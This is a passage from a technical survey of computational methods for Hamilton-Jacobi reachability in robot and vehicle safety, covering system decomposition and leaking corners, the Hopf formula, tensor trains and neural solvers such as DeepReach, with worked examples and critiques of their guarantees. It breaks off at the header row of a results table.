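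At such speeds, a robot can recompute its tube whenever the wind or the road surface changes, instead of relying on one computed before the trip. On a small computer made for robots, the 51-point Air3D tube takes 29 milliseconds, fast enough for about 35 updates a second. However, computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Weekly and Bayen write that these tools "only move the constants", and above four variables they recommend splitting the system or training a neural network. The day-long run with 25 points per axis appears to be the largest full-grid computation with any of these tools. Bui and colleagues regard six variables as the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

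### Splitting a system into parts

Many vehicle models have variables that barely interact. A simple car model with constant speed has a position $(p_x, p_y)$ and a heading $\theta$. The heading affects both coordinates, but neither coordinate affects the other or the heading. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) splits this model into two overlapping subsystems, $(p_x, \theta)$ and $(p_y, \theta)$. Each is self-contained, meaning that its motion doesn't depend on the variable it leaves out.

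Suppose the car has to avoid a square box with $|p_x| \le 0.5$ and $|p_y| \le 0.5$. It is in the box only if both conditions hold, so the failure function is $l = \max(l_1, l_2)$, with one part for each subsystem. For the backward reachable set, where only the final state counts,

$$\sup_u \max(l_1, l_2) = \max\big(\sup_u l_1,\; \sup_u l_2\big).$$

The car misses the box if it is outside it in just one coordinate, and any control that achieves this in one subsystem also works for the whole car. The two smaller solutions therefore give the exact answer. With 251 points per axis, the direct computation took Chen and colleagues about 80 minutes, and the split one took 30 seconds. Smoothing also affects the split version slightly less because its grids have fewer axes.

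With two separate obstacles the car fails if *either* condition holds, so $l = \min(l_1,l_2)$, and the equality becomes an inequality:

$$\sup_u \min(l_1, l_2) \le \min\big(\sup_u l_1,\; \sup_u l_2\big).$$

The right-hand side can be too high because it allows a different control for each subsystem, while the real car has only one. The table summarizes Chen and colleagues' results for backward reachable sets without disturbances. "Separate controls" means that no control input affects both subsystems.

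| Task | Region | Separate controls | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Both conditions hold | Exact | Exact |
| Avoid | Either condition holds | Exact | Can label unsafe states safe |
| Reach | Either condition holds | Exact | Exact |
| Reach | Both conditions hold | Exact | Can include states that cannot reach the target |

If a disturbance affects both subsystems, the recombined set for the box may be too large but never too small, because the computation assumes each subsystem faces its own worst disturbance, and the real disturbance cannot be both at once.

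The savings increase with the number of variables. Chen and colleagues split a ten-variable quadrotor into parts with four, four and two variables. At 101 points per axis, the three grids hold about 208 million values instead of $10^{20}$. For systems whose parts share no variables, *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) had already built the full value function as the maximum of the subsystems' values.

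### Tubes are harder to split than sets

A car can pass through the strip $|p_x| \le 0.5$ at one moment and through $|p_y| \le 0.5$ at another without ever entering the box. The intersection of the two subsystems' tubes wrongly includes states from which this happens, so it can be much too large. It has no false-safe states, however, because a car that must enter the box must also enter both strips.

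Chen and colleagues instead compute the recombined set for every shorter horizon and take the union. As the moving-point example showed, the union can miss part of the tube. This can happen even when none of the sets is empty, although they state that the union then equals the tube. If the moving-point example has a second failure region, $x \ge 10$, the set for every horizon contains the states beyond 10, so none is empty. A point that starts at $-2$ still has to pass through $[0,1]$ within three seconds, but the union doesn't include it. For a box without disturbances, the true tube therefore lies between the union of the sets and the intersection of the subsystems' tubes, and only the intersection is safe to use without further checks.

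### Leaking corners

States where the recombined value differs from the true one are called leaking corners. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 m from a wall, with a truck 5 m behind it that keeps going at 10 m/s. The car can brake at 5 m/s² but cannot accelerate. For the wall alone, $V = 2$ m, because the car can stop in 10 m. For the truck alone, $V = 5$ m, because the gap stays constant if the car does not brake. The recombined value is the smaller of the two, 2 m, so the state appears safe. But the truck is 17 m from the wall and approaching it at 10 m/s, so the car must hit one or the other within 1.7 seconds.

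When the task is to reach a target, the leak occurs at corners. Suppose a point can move at up to 1 m/s in any direction and has to reach the square $|x|, |y| \le 1$. Each subsystem allows full speed along its own axis, so together they allow a diagonal speed of 1.41 m/s. The recombined set for 0.2 seconds therefore includes the state $(1.2, 1.2)$, although the point needs 0.28 seconds to reach the square from there.

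*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair. The method first finds states where the conflict between controls matters. It takes the best control for the subsystem that determines the recombined value and computes how much that control would lower the other subsystem's value. If the loss exceeds the difference between the two subsystems' values, the state is a leaking corner. In the car example with a two-second horizon, braking for the wall lowers the truck's value from 5 m to −5 m. This 10 m loss exceeds the 3 m difference, so the method flags the state.

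The solver then recomputes only the flagged states, using the full equation. Whenever a value changes, it recomputes the neighbours, continuing outward until no values change. Detection can therefore miss some states, as long as it finds at least one in each connected group. For the square target on a grid of 101 by 101 points, 1,344 values were wrong after ten time steps, and the method flagged only 1,001 states. After local updating, every value was within 0.001 of the direct grid solution. The whole process took 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.34 for the direct computation.

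He and colleagues also tested a six-variable quadrotor with 21 points per axis. After one time step of 0.02 seconds, 3.9 million of the 86 million values were wrong, and the repair corrected all of them. For a horizon of 0.1 seconds, the split computation took 12 seconds and the repair took 251, running in ordinary Python without parallel processing. They report accuracy only for the first step, and 0.1 seconds is a very short horizon for collision avoidance.

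The "ground truth" in these tests is the direct solution on the same grid, which has its own errors. For the square target, the exact gap between the true and recombined values after one step is at most 0.006, but the reported gap is 0.02. Smoothing in the reference solution probably causes the rest of the gap. The tests therefore show that the repair reproduces a full-grid solution, including its errors. The repair saves time but not memory because it also stores the full grid, so it could not be applied to a ten-variable quadrotor.

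Local updating can also improve a value function from another source. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* starts from an approximate $V$ instead of from $l$, which is called warm starting. If the starting function is nowhere above $l$, the exact solution from it is never higher than the exact solution from $l$. Warm starting then does not itself cause any unsafe state to be marked safe, though it can leave the tube too large.

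### Treating missing variables as disturbances

Some systems have no self-contained parts. Li (2020), in *Enabling Safe and Robust Control of Robots via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, splits them anyway and treats any variable that a subsystem lacks as a disturbance. His test case is a chain in which each variable drives the one before it:

$$z_1' = z_2 + d, \quad z_2' = z_3, \quad z_3' = z_4, \quad z_4' = u.$$

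The subsystems are the pairs $(z_1,z_2)$, $(z_2,z_3)$ and $(z_3,z_4)$. The first pair depends on $z_3$, which it does not contain. Assuming the worst $z_3$ would make the tube far too large, so Li solves all three pairs together and restricts $z_3$ to values in the second pair's current tube. The maximum of the three solutions never exceeds the true $V$, so in theory the recombined tube contains the true one.

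The split computation took 2.5 seconds, and the full four-variable computation took 420 seconds. The recombined tube was slightly larger than the directly computed one, consistent with the proof, except at a few places that Li attributes to numerical error. The proof assumes the smaller equations are solved exactly, so grid errors can still produce false-safe states. Li then split a six-variable car model, with separate forward and sideways speeds, into six parts of two or three variables each. Computing its tube for a two-second horizon took 17 minutes. He had no full six-variable solution to compare it with, so how much larger it is than the true tube is unknown.

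## Solving without a grid by the Hopf formula and low-rank tensors

Splitting a system saves computation when its parts barely interact. The Hopf formula instead relies on simple dynamics, and it computes the value at one state without computing it anywhere else. Low-rank tensor methods keep the grid but compress the values on it, which requires a simple value function.

### The Hopf formula

Suppose the velocity depends on the control and the disturbance but not on the state, so the Hamiltonian $H(p)$ depends only on the gradient $p$. Suppose also that the failure function $l$ is convex, or bowl-shaped, which makes the failure set convex. With $s$ seconds left, the value for the backward reachable set is then

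$$W(x,t) = \max_p \big\{\, p\cdot x - l^*(p) + s\,H(p) \,\big\}.$$

The vector $p$ has one component for each state variable, so a ten-variable system requires a search over ten numbers. Hopf proposed the formula in 1965, and Bardi and Evans proved in 1984 that it gives the viscosity solution.

The function $l^*$ is the convex conjugate of $l$:

$$l^*(p) = \max_x \big\{\, p\cdot x - l(x) \,\big\}.$$

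Among all planes with slope $p$, the plane $p\cdot x - l^*(p)$ is the highest that never rises above $l$. If $l$ is convex, it is the maximum of these planes over all slopes $p$. The Hopf formula solves the equation for each plane separately, which is easy because a plane has the same gradient everywhere, so it rises by $sH(p)$ over $s$ seconds. The formula then takes the maximum of the resulting planes.

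The moving point from the earlier sections shows how this works. Its speed is between 1 and 2, and the failure set is $[0,1]$. A line with a slope between $-1$ and 1 touches $l$ at its lowest point, where $x = 0.5$ and $l = -0.5$, so $l^*(p) = 0.5p + 0.5$. Any steeper line would rise above $l$ somewhere, so $l^*$ is infinite and the search can ignore it. The control wants to maximize $l$, so $H(p) = 2p$ for positive $p$ and $H(p) = p$ for negative $p$. The formula becomes

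$$W = \max_{-1\le p\le 1}\big\{\, p(x-0.5) - 0.5 + sH(p) \,\big\}.$$

The expression in braces is linear on each side of $p=0$, so its maximum is at $p=-1$, $0$ or $1$. It equals $-(x+s)$ at $p=-1$ and $x+2s-1$ at $p=1$, and its value at $p=0$ never exceeds the larger of these. The maximum is therefore the larger of the two, which is the solution found before.

The formula can also give the tube. The freezing argument showed that the tube's equation has $\min(0,H)$ in place of $H$, and this too depends only on $p$. Making the replacement gives

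$$V = \max\big(-x-s,\; x-1,\; -0.5\big),$$

which is zero or below on $[-3,1]$ when $s=3$. That is exactly the tube that the union of the sets missed.

### Time per state

In some problems the search splits into one small problem for each variable. Darbon and Osher (2016), in *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, work out a case in which each coordinate can move at up to unit speed and the target is an ellipsoid. If the target is the unit ball, with $l = \tfrac12(\sum x_i^2 - 1)$, and the control tries to reach it, their result reduces to

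$$W = \tfrac12\sum_i \max(|x_i|-s,\,0)^2 - \tfrac12.$$

Take ten variables, all equal to 1. The state can reach the ball once $10(1-s)^2 \le 1$, which happens after about 0.68 seconds.

Most of their test problems need an iterative search. They timed 20 combinations of Hamiltonian and target function on one laptop core, averaging over a million random states and horizons. The table shows the fastest and slowest combinations, in microseconds per state.

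| State variables | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 109 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 324 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 692 |

The fastest combination is essentially the ten-variable example above. For the slowest, quadrupling the number of variables multiplies the time by 35, which is far from exponential growth. The computations for different states are independent, so they also run well in parallel. In one 16-variable case, 16 cores cut the time from 324 to 22 microseconds.

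The search also returns the gradient of $W$, because the optimal $p$ equals the gradient wherever the gradient exists. A safety filter needs only the value and gradient at the current state, so the Hopf formula suits it. Mapping a whole tube is still slow. At 100 microseconds per state, one core would take about seven hours to fill a six-variable grid with 25 points per axis, and each further variable would multiply that time by at least 25.

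The dynamics in these tests are much simpler than a vehicle's, because there is no disturbance and the control sets the state's velocity directly. Darbon and Osher also handle targets made of several convex pieces by solving for each piece and taking the lowest value. This is valid when a single player is trying to reach any one of the pieces.

### Linear systems

Even the car and the wall violate the first assumption, because the rate at which the distance changes depends on the speed. A change of variables fixes this for linear systems,

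$$x' = Ax + Bu + Cd.$$

Replace the state by $z = e^{sA}x$, the state in which the system would finish if it received no further input. Without inputs $z$ stays constant, so all its motion comes from the control and the disturbance. With $\sigma$ seconds left, the Hamiltonian is

$$H(p,\sigma) = \max_u \min_d\; p\cdot e^{\sigma A}(Bu+Cd),$$

and the generalized Hopf formula is

$$W = \max_p \Big\{\, p\cdot z - l^*(p) + \int_0^s H(p,\sigma)\,d\sigma \,\Big\}.$$

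If $A$, $B$ or $C$ changes with time, the same method works with a different matrix in place of $e^{\sigma A}$.

For the car, with $d$ again the distance to the wall, coasting would leave it at distance $d - sv$. Braking fully with $\sigma$ seconds left adds to the final distance at a rate of $a\sigma$. The failure function $l = d$ is itself a plane, so there is only one $p$ to consider, and

$$W = d - sv + \int_0^s a\sigma\,d\sigma = d - sv + \tfrac12 as^2.$$

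This agrees with the earlier short-horizon formula. But for a car 5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and four seconds left, it gives $W = 5$ m, which wrongly suggests that the car is safe. In the linear model, the car travels 5 m past the wall before stopping, and the same acceleration then carries it back out. The formula misses this collision because it gives the reachable set for exactly four seconds rather than the tube, which covers all times up to four seconds.

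Freezing no longer helps, because it would also have to stop the drift $Ax$, which the change of variables assumes never stops. One can instead compute $W$ for many horizons and keep the lowest value. For the car this gives the right answer, $d - 10$, because full braking is best at every horizon. In general it gives the union of the sets, which can leave out part of the tube. Lee and Tomlin published a related formula for reach-avoid problems in 2020, but the applications to nonlinear vehicles described below all compute sets.

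### What a second player changes

The search over $p$ is easy when the expression in braces has a single peak. A concave $H$ guarantees this, but in an avoidance problem $H$ is concave only if the disturbance is at least as strong as the control in every direction. The search is harder when the control can do more than the disturbance, as it can for the moving point, which has no disturbance. At $x=-0.8$ with one second left, the point's expression has a peak of $-0.2$ at $p=-1$ and another of $0.2$ at $p=1$. A search that starts at a negative $p$ stops at the lower peak and labels the state unsafe, although the point can finish at 1.2 by moving at full speed.

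The usual remedy is to search from several starting points, as Bansal and colleagues describe. The search is often still fast. *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) reports that work by Chow, Darbon, Osher and Yin on nonconvex problems and games reached 4,096 state variables, and a companion paper reports times in milliseconds.

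The formula itself can also fail when $H$ is neither convex nor concave and changes with time, as is the case in most linear games. Suppose a point moves on a line and the failure set is $|x| \le 0.5$. Only the disturbance can move the point in the first second, and only the control can move it in the last second, each at up to 1 m/s. Their contributions to the integral, $-|p|$ and $|p|$, cancel, so the Hopf formula gives $W = |x| - 0.5$ and wrongly classifies the states near zero as unsafe. Wherever the disturbance leaves the point, the control can make it finish at least one metre from zero, so the true value is never below 0.5 and every state is safe.

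An incomplete search and a nonconvex Hamiltonian can only make the computed value too low. Each rising plane satisfies the equation exactly and starts at or below $l$, so it is a subsolution and never exceeds the true $W$. The maximum of the planes cannot exceed $W$ either, and an incomplete search can only lower it. In an avoidance problem, these errors can produce only false-unsafe states. Sharpless and colleagues rely on the same one-sided property.

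When the task is to reach a target, a value that is too low is dangerous. If the players in the last example are swapped, so that the control moves first and tries to finish in $|x| \le 0.5$, the formula implies that the control can succeed from anywhere in that interval. In fact, the disturbance can always push the point out during the last second.

### Treating linearization error as a disturbance

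Most vehicles have nonlinear dynamics. A simple approach is to linearize the dynamics and ignore the error, as Kirchner, Mar and colleagues did for pursuit problems in *Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017). They avoided a grid partly for speed, because an earlier four-variable game had taken up to four minutes on a coarse grid and an hour on a finer one, too slow for use in flight. But their result describes the linear model and is not guaranteed to be conservative for the real vehicle. *Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for State-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017), by Chow and colleagues, tries to go beyond linear systems in a different way, by conjecturing a formula for Hamiltonians that depend on the state.

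Sharpless and colleagues restored the guarantee by treating the linearization error as an extra disturbance. For example, a car at 10 m/s with heading $\theta$ drifts sideways at $10\sin\theta$, which a linear model replaces with $10\,\theta$. As long as the heading stays within 0.5 radians, the two differ by at most 0.21 m/s. If the linear car can withstand an extra sideways push of that size, so can the real one. The method has four steps:

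1. Find a region that contains every trajectory that could end in the failure set under any inputs. Fast methods that propagate simple shapes can do this in many dimensions.
2. Bound the largest difference between the nonlinear and linear dynamics in that region.
3. Add a player on the disturbance's side who can apply any error up to that bound.
4. Solve the linear game with the Hopf formula.

The new player can choose the true error, so the worst case in the linear game is at least as bad as in the real one. In an avoidance problem, the computed value therefore never exceeds the true $W$, so the computed set contains the true set. The extra player also makes the Hamiltonian closer to concave, which helps the search. When the goal is to reach a target, however, the player opposes the control and can make the search harder.

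A larger region makes the answer more cautious. If the car's heading can vary by one radian, the error bound rises from 0.21 to 1.6 m/s, enough to move the car 3.2 m sideways in two seconds. Sharpless and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this effect. The error bound can change with time, because trajectories that are about to reach the failure set occupy a smaller region. The region can also leave out the control's influence, and one can intersect the sets from several linear models.

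Their main test is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two variables. In their plots, for horizons of up to about 0.4 time units, the computed sets contain the grid solution and are clearly smaller than the region from step 1. They do not report the excess as an area or a distance, so readers can judge how conservative the method is only from the plots. *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) describes this method as overly conservative for long horizons or strongly nonlinear systems.

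The second paper adds variables that make the system more nearly linear. Suppose $x_1' = \mu x_1$ and $x_2' = \lambda(x_2 - x_1^2)$. With $g = x_1^2$ as a third variable, $g' = 2\mu g$ and the whole system is linear. A control $u$ that acts on $x_1$ breaks this linearity, because its effect on $g$ is $2x_1u$, so the linear model has an error that must be bounded. On the Van der Pol oscillator, adding more variables did not always tighten the set, because the guarantee depends on the largest error and only the average error fell. The paper estimates the largest error on a grid of states, so the bound in its examples is approximate.

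*Computing Forward Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Adaptive Multirotor Controllers* (2022) applies the generalized formula to a drone and allows the linearization error to be "either bounded or neglected", but only bounding it gives a guarantee. *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games* (2024) uses linear solutions to guide the training of neural networks.

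### Five pursuers

The largest example in the first paper by Sharpless and colleagues has 15 variables. Five pursuing cars surround a sixth, the evader, at a distance of 3 units. All six drive at 3 units per second, and a pursuer captures the evader by coming within 0.5 units of it. Computing the evader's whole plan took 0.15 seconds. The region from step 1 could not rule out capture, but the game's value was positive, which Sharpless and colleagues take as proof that the evader can escape. The evader did escape in a simulation against pursuers that used a different controller.

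The proof has two gaps that also came up in earlier sections. Sharpless and colleagues compute a value for each pursuer separately and take the lowest, citing Darbon and Osher's rule for targets made of several pieces. That rule assumes a convex Hamiltonian in Darbon and Osher's sign convention, which amounts to assuming one player who wants to reach any of the pieces. Here the evader must avoid all the pursuers with a single steering input, so a state that is safe against each one separately may still be unsafe against them together, as with several pursuers in Air3D. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that the Hamiltonian in this game may be nonconvex, so the rule is not guaranteed to apply.

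The second gap is the difference between the sets and the tube. The check that the value is positive at each horizon up to one second shows that the starting state is outside every set, but does not prove that it is outside the tube.

### Nonlinear coordinates

A change of coordinates can sometimes remove the nonlinearity of the uncontrolled motion. In the example above, $x_1^2$ grows at the constant relative rate $2\mu$ when there is no input. Such a function is called a Koopman eigenfunction, and using a full set of them as coordinates makes the uncontrolled motion linear. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (Sutavani and Vaidya, 2026) estimates these functions from short simulations and then applies the Hopf formula. The effect of the inputs still varies with the state, so the paper either replaces it with its average, which gives no guarantee, or bounds it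 from both sides, which gives one set inside the true set and another that contains it.

In a two-variable test with known eigenfunctions, the grid solution lay between the two bounds. A second test, on a robot arm with two joints and four variables, used averages, and the computed set was larger than the grid solution. The task was to reach a target, so the arm may not reach it from the extra states. Part of the difference may be grid error.

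Sutavani and Vaidya had no grid solution to compare with theirs for a three-jointed arm with six variables, because the Level Set Toolbox ran out of memory at 21 points per axis. Such a comparison should be possible, since He and colleagues and Bui and colleagues have solved six-variable problems on grids of that size or larger. The bounds also require the search over $p$ to find the true maximum. Unless this can be certified, Sutavani and Vaidya treat their answer as a numerical approximation.

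### Tensor trains

Low-rank methods do not restrict the dynamics in this way. They use patterns in the table of grid values to describe it with fewer numbers. For example, $V(x,y) = xy$ has 10,201 values on a 101 by 101 grid, but each is the product of one number from a list of 101 $x$ values and one from a list of 101 $y$ values. The function $x + y$ needs a sum of two such products, $x\cdot 1$ and $1\cdot y$. The rank is the number of products required.

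A tensor train extends this to many variables. It writes each entry of the table as a product of matrices, one for each variable:

$$V(i_1,\dots,i_n) \approx G_1(i_1)\,G_2(i_2)\cdots G_n(i_n).$$

Here $i_k$ is the grid position along axis $k$. The first factor is a row and the last a column, so the product is a single number. The sizes of the matrices in between are the ranks. If they are all $r$ and each axis has $N$ points, the train stores $2Nr + (n-2)Nr^2$ numbers. For ten variables with 101 points per axis:

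| Rank | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 8 kilobytes |
| 10 | 82,820 | 0.66 megabytes |
| 100 | 8.1 million | 65 megabytes |
| Full grid | $1.1\times10^{20}$ | almost 900 million terabytes |

If the rank stays fixed, storage grows linearly with the number of variables. The difficulty of a problem then depends mainly on its rank, which nobody knows in advance. *Generative Modelling with Tensor Train approximations of Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman equations* (2024) uses a functional tensor train, which stores polynomial coefficients for each variable instead of grid values. *Solving high-dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with functional hierarchical tensor* (2024) uses a hierarchical format, which arranges the factors in a tree.

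The value functions of some control problems have very low rank. One example is regulation, which means keeping a system near a set point while minimizing a cost that adds up over time. If the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, the value function is also quadratic. Splitting the list of variables into two parts then lets the value function be written as a sum with one term for each part and at most one more for each variable in the smaller part. With ten variables, the smaller part has at most five, so the rank is at most 7.

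The best-known applications are close to this favourable case. Dolgov, Kalise and Kunisch (2021) stabilized systems of about a hundred variables from discretized physics equations. *Approximating the Stationary Bellman Equation by Hierarchical Tensor Products* (Oster, Sallandt and Schneider, 2019) treats similar infinite-horizon problems. *Data-driven Tensor Train Gradient Cross Approximation for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2022) fits a tensor train to sampled values and gradients. Gorodetsky, Karaman and Marzouk (2015, 2018) worked on vehicle motion with up to seven variables, but with random noise, which tends to smooth out kinks in the value function.

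### Kinks and the minimum with $l$

The value function of a tube has kinks, and their direction affects its rank. The function $|x| + |y|$ has kinks along the axes and a rank of only 2. But $\max(x,y)$, which has a kink along the diagonal, has the full rank of 101 on a grid with 101 points per axis. Functions like $\max(x,y)$ describe the corners of box-shaped obstacles.

An approximation can use a lower rank. On the unit square, a standard expansion with 12 products matches $\max(x,y)$ with a root-mean-square error of about 0.002. The error on the kink is about 0.01, or about one metre if each axis covers 100 m, and halving it takes roughly twice as many products. The approximation is too high on the kink, so a state just inside the corner of an obstacle can become false-safe. For $\min(x,y)$, which describes two separate obstacles, it is too low there.

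The tube equation creates such kinks repeatedly, because at every step the solver replaces $V$ by the smaller of $V$ and $l$. This operation does not preserve low rank. For example, the functions $x$ and $y$ each have rank 1, but their minimum has rank 101. A tensor-train solver would therefore have to compress the result again after each step, and each compression adds an error of unknown sign. The solver could add a margin, as grid solvers do, but the margin would have to cover the largest error, which is hard to measure when nobody can inspect the full table.

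None of the tensor studies above computes a worst-case tube; they solve problems with a single player and a cost that accumulates over time. If anyone has computed such a tube with tensor trains, the result is not well known. Compressing an existing grid solution to a three-variable problem, such as Air3D, would show what rank is needed to keep the largest error below a given bound. It would not show what rank is needed for ten variables, because the rank can grow with the number of variables.

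## Neural networks trained on the equation

A neural network can represent the value function without the table of grid values that a tensor train compresses. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) introduced a method in which a network takes a state $x$ and a time $t$ and returns the value there. The network's output is written $V_\theta(x,t)$, where $\theta$ is the set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Bansal and Tomlin's network has three hidden layers of 512 units each and fewer than a million weights in all. Each extra state variable adds only 512 weights to the network, whereas it multiplies the size of a grid by about a hundred.

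### Training without examples

Networks usually learn from examples with correct answers, but nobody has a list of correct values for a ten-variable system. DeepReach uses the differential equation instead. At any state and time, a program can compute exactly how fast the network's output changes with each input. These rates go into the variational inequality, which gives the residual

$$R(x,t) = \min\big(V_t + H(x,\nabla V),\; l(x) - V\big),$$

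with $V_\theta$ in place of $V$. For the true value function, $R=0$ wherever there is a gradient. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\text{average of } |V_\theta(x,T)-l(x)| \;+\; \lambda \times \text{average of } |R(x,t)|.$$

The first term compares the network with the failure function at the end of the horizon, the only time when the solution is known in advance. Without this term, the constant function $V=-1$ from the car example would have a loss of zero. $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Bansal and Tomlin chose it so that the terms were about equal at the start of training.

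Suppose that early in training, the network's output for the car and the wall is the distance $d$. For a car at 10 m/s, $V_t = 0$ and $H = -10$, so the residual is $-10$. The equation requires $V$ to fall by 10 m for each extra second of horizon here, but the output stays constant. Negative residuals are the dangerous ones because they accompany values that are too high.

### Sines, and training backward in time

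The loss and the control that a safety filter applies both depend on the gradient of $V$, so a network with accurate values but a poor gradient is of little use. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The output of a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between them. In the car example, the slope of $V$ with respect to speed is $-v/a$, which changes steadily, and a ReLU network can only approximate it in steps.

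Bansal and Tomlin used the sine function instead. The derivative of a sine is another sine, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so the network's gradient varies as smoothly as its output. Smoothness cannot fully explain the advantage of sines, however, because Bansal and Tomlin also tried tanh and the sigmoid, which are both smooth. On Air3D, the errors with these functions and with ReLU were about ten times as large as with sines. Park and Tu later trained accurate networks with swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, so sines are not essential.

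The order of training matters more, because the residual only relates the value at one moment to the values just after it. A network can therefore satisfy the equation early in the horizon and still be wrong there if its later values are wrong. To address this, Bansal and Tomlin trained the network first at time $T$ alone, for 10,000 iterations on Air3D. Over the next 100,000 iterations, they gradually extended the range of times backward to the start of the horizon, using 65,000 random states in each.

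In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) removed this schedule from a later version of the method to test how much it contributes. The share of the state space that they could confirm as safe fell from 94 percent to zero for a quadrotor and from 76 percent to zero for a race car. Removing the schedule made little difference for a simple drone that moves only up and down.

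### The first tests

For Air3D, Bansal and Tomlin used small vehicles with a speed of 0.75 m/s, a collision radius of 0.25 m and a one-second horizon. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor. The mean squared error against the exact solution was $1.9\times10^{-4}$, a typical error of 1.4 cm, or 5.5 percent of the collision radius. On Mitchell's coarsest grid, the average error was 0.26 percent of the radius. The two measures differ somewhat because squaring gives more weight to large errors, but the grid was clearly more accurate. Current grid solvers are also far faster, taking about a tenth of a second for this problem.

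The learned tube and a grid tube disagreed on 0.43 percent of the volume, counting errors in both directions. This may be a larger error than it seems, because tubes occupy little of the state space. In a version of Air3D that Givens and colleagues used, the tube fills 8.6 percent of the space. If the 0.43 percent is a share of the whole space, it equals about a twentieth of that tube's volume.

Bansal and Tomlin then posed the same game in six variables, with a separate position and heading for each vehicle. The error was almost the same, at $2.1\times10^{-4}$, and training took 17 hours.

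The two larger experiments were the reason for developing the method. The first has nine variables and three vehicles, a pursuer and two evaders. The pursuer tries to cause a collision between any two of the three, and the evaders cooperate to prevent it. The baseline was the union of the tubes for each pair of vehicles, which is too small because an evader dodging the pursuer may run into the other evader. After 20 hours of training, a slice of the learned tube showed an unsafe region outside this union. In simulations, the pursuer drove the evaders into each other when the vehicles started inside this region, and the evaders narrowly escaped when they started just outside it.

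These simulations are consistent with a correct tube but don't prove that the tube is correct. All three vehicles followed the learned value function, so better-controlled evaders might have avoided the collision, and a better pursuer might have prevented the escape. Bansal and Tomlin report no error for this problem because it has no known solution.

The ten-variable experiment is a reach-avoid problem in which a car has to steer around a stranded vehicle while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Each moving car has five variables: two for position, plus heading, speed and steering angle. Training took 25 hours. The baseline planned paths led to a collision. With the learned safety filter active, the oncoming car swerved toward the kerb, the first car turned more tightly around the obstacle, and both reached their goals. In another run, the first car ignored the filter and the oncoming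 car swerved harder. This problem has no known solution either, and the evidence is a few simulated runs.

### How a small residual can hide a wrong boundary

It is tempting to treat a low loss as evidence of an accurate tube. An example that can be worked out by hand shows why this is unsafe. A vehicle approaches an infinitely wide wall at 1 m/s and can also move sideways at up to 1 m/s. The failure function is the distance $d$ to the wall. Moving sideways does not help, so the true value with $s$ seconds left is $V = d - s$. Now consider

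$$\hat V = d - s + \max(0,\; s - |y|),$$

where $y$ is the sideways position. This would be the correct value function if the vehicle could stop on reaching the line $y = 0$, which it cannot.

The function $\hat V$ equals $l$ at the end of the horizon and never exceeds $l$. Its residual is zero on both sides of the line $y=0$. Its only fault is an upward-pointing kink along that line, like the ridge of the tent in the theorem section. A smooth network would round off the kink. If the rounding extends 1 cm to each side, the residual is $-1$ on the line and shrinks to zero 1 cm away. Its average size over all states within 10 m of the line is 0.0005.

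The tube is still badly wrong. With five seconds left, a vehicle 3 m from the wall and 1 m from the line has $\hat V = 2$ m, although its true value is $-2$ m. A quarter of the true tube within 10 m of the line is wrongly classified as safe. The error spreads this far because the control steers toward high values, so one region wrongly classified as safe makes every state that can reach it look safe.

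Of 65,000 random training points, about 65 would land in the strip. Training could reduce the loss further by narrowing the strip, without removing the false refuge. With more variables, a fault can be narrow in several directions, and random points would almost never land in it. The largest residual stays at 1 however narrow the strip becomes, so the error bounds described later require a limit on the residual at every state.

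This kind of failure also happens in practice. Feng, Qiu and Bansal warn that the learned function can be far from the truth even when the training loss looks low. Their example is the drone that moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling 3 m apart. Its state is its height and speed, and the network also takes the motor's strength as an input. DeepReach's mean squared error was 7.81, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.8 m, although no point in the room is more than 1.5 m from the floor or ceiling. The network greatly overestimated the safe region.

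The loss also ignores the sign of the residual. Givens and colleagues retrained DeepReach on four systems and found violations on the dangerous side at 25 to 52 percent of sampled states. They and others have since developed one-sided losses, which a later section covers.

### Building in the known end

Most of the successors to DeepReach each repair a particular fault. The first fault is that the network only approximates the failure function at time $T$, and any error there spreads backward through the whole horizon. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed this error with a method called ExactBC. They wrote the value function as

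$$V_\theta(x,t) = l(x) + (T-t)\,O_\theta(x,t),$$

where $O_\theta$ is the output of the network. At $t=T$ the second term vanishes, so $V_\theta = l$ whatever the weights are. The loss then needs only the residual, and there is no $\lambda$ to choose.

Most of their test systems are too large for a fine grid, so they measured the "recovered volume". This uses a correction by Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, which simulates trajectories from random states and raises the threshold for calling a state safe until failures among the remaining states are rare. The recovered volume is the share of the state space that still counts as safe, or as able to reach the target. These are averages over five training runs, with failures limited to about one in 10,000:

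| System | Variables | DeepReach | ExactBC | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
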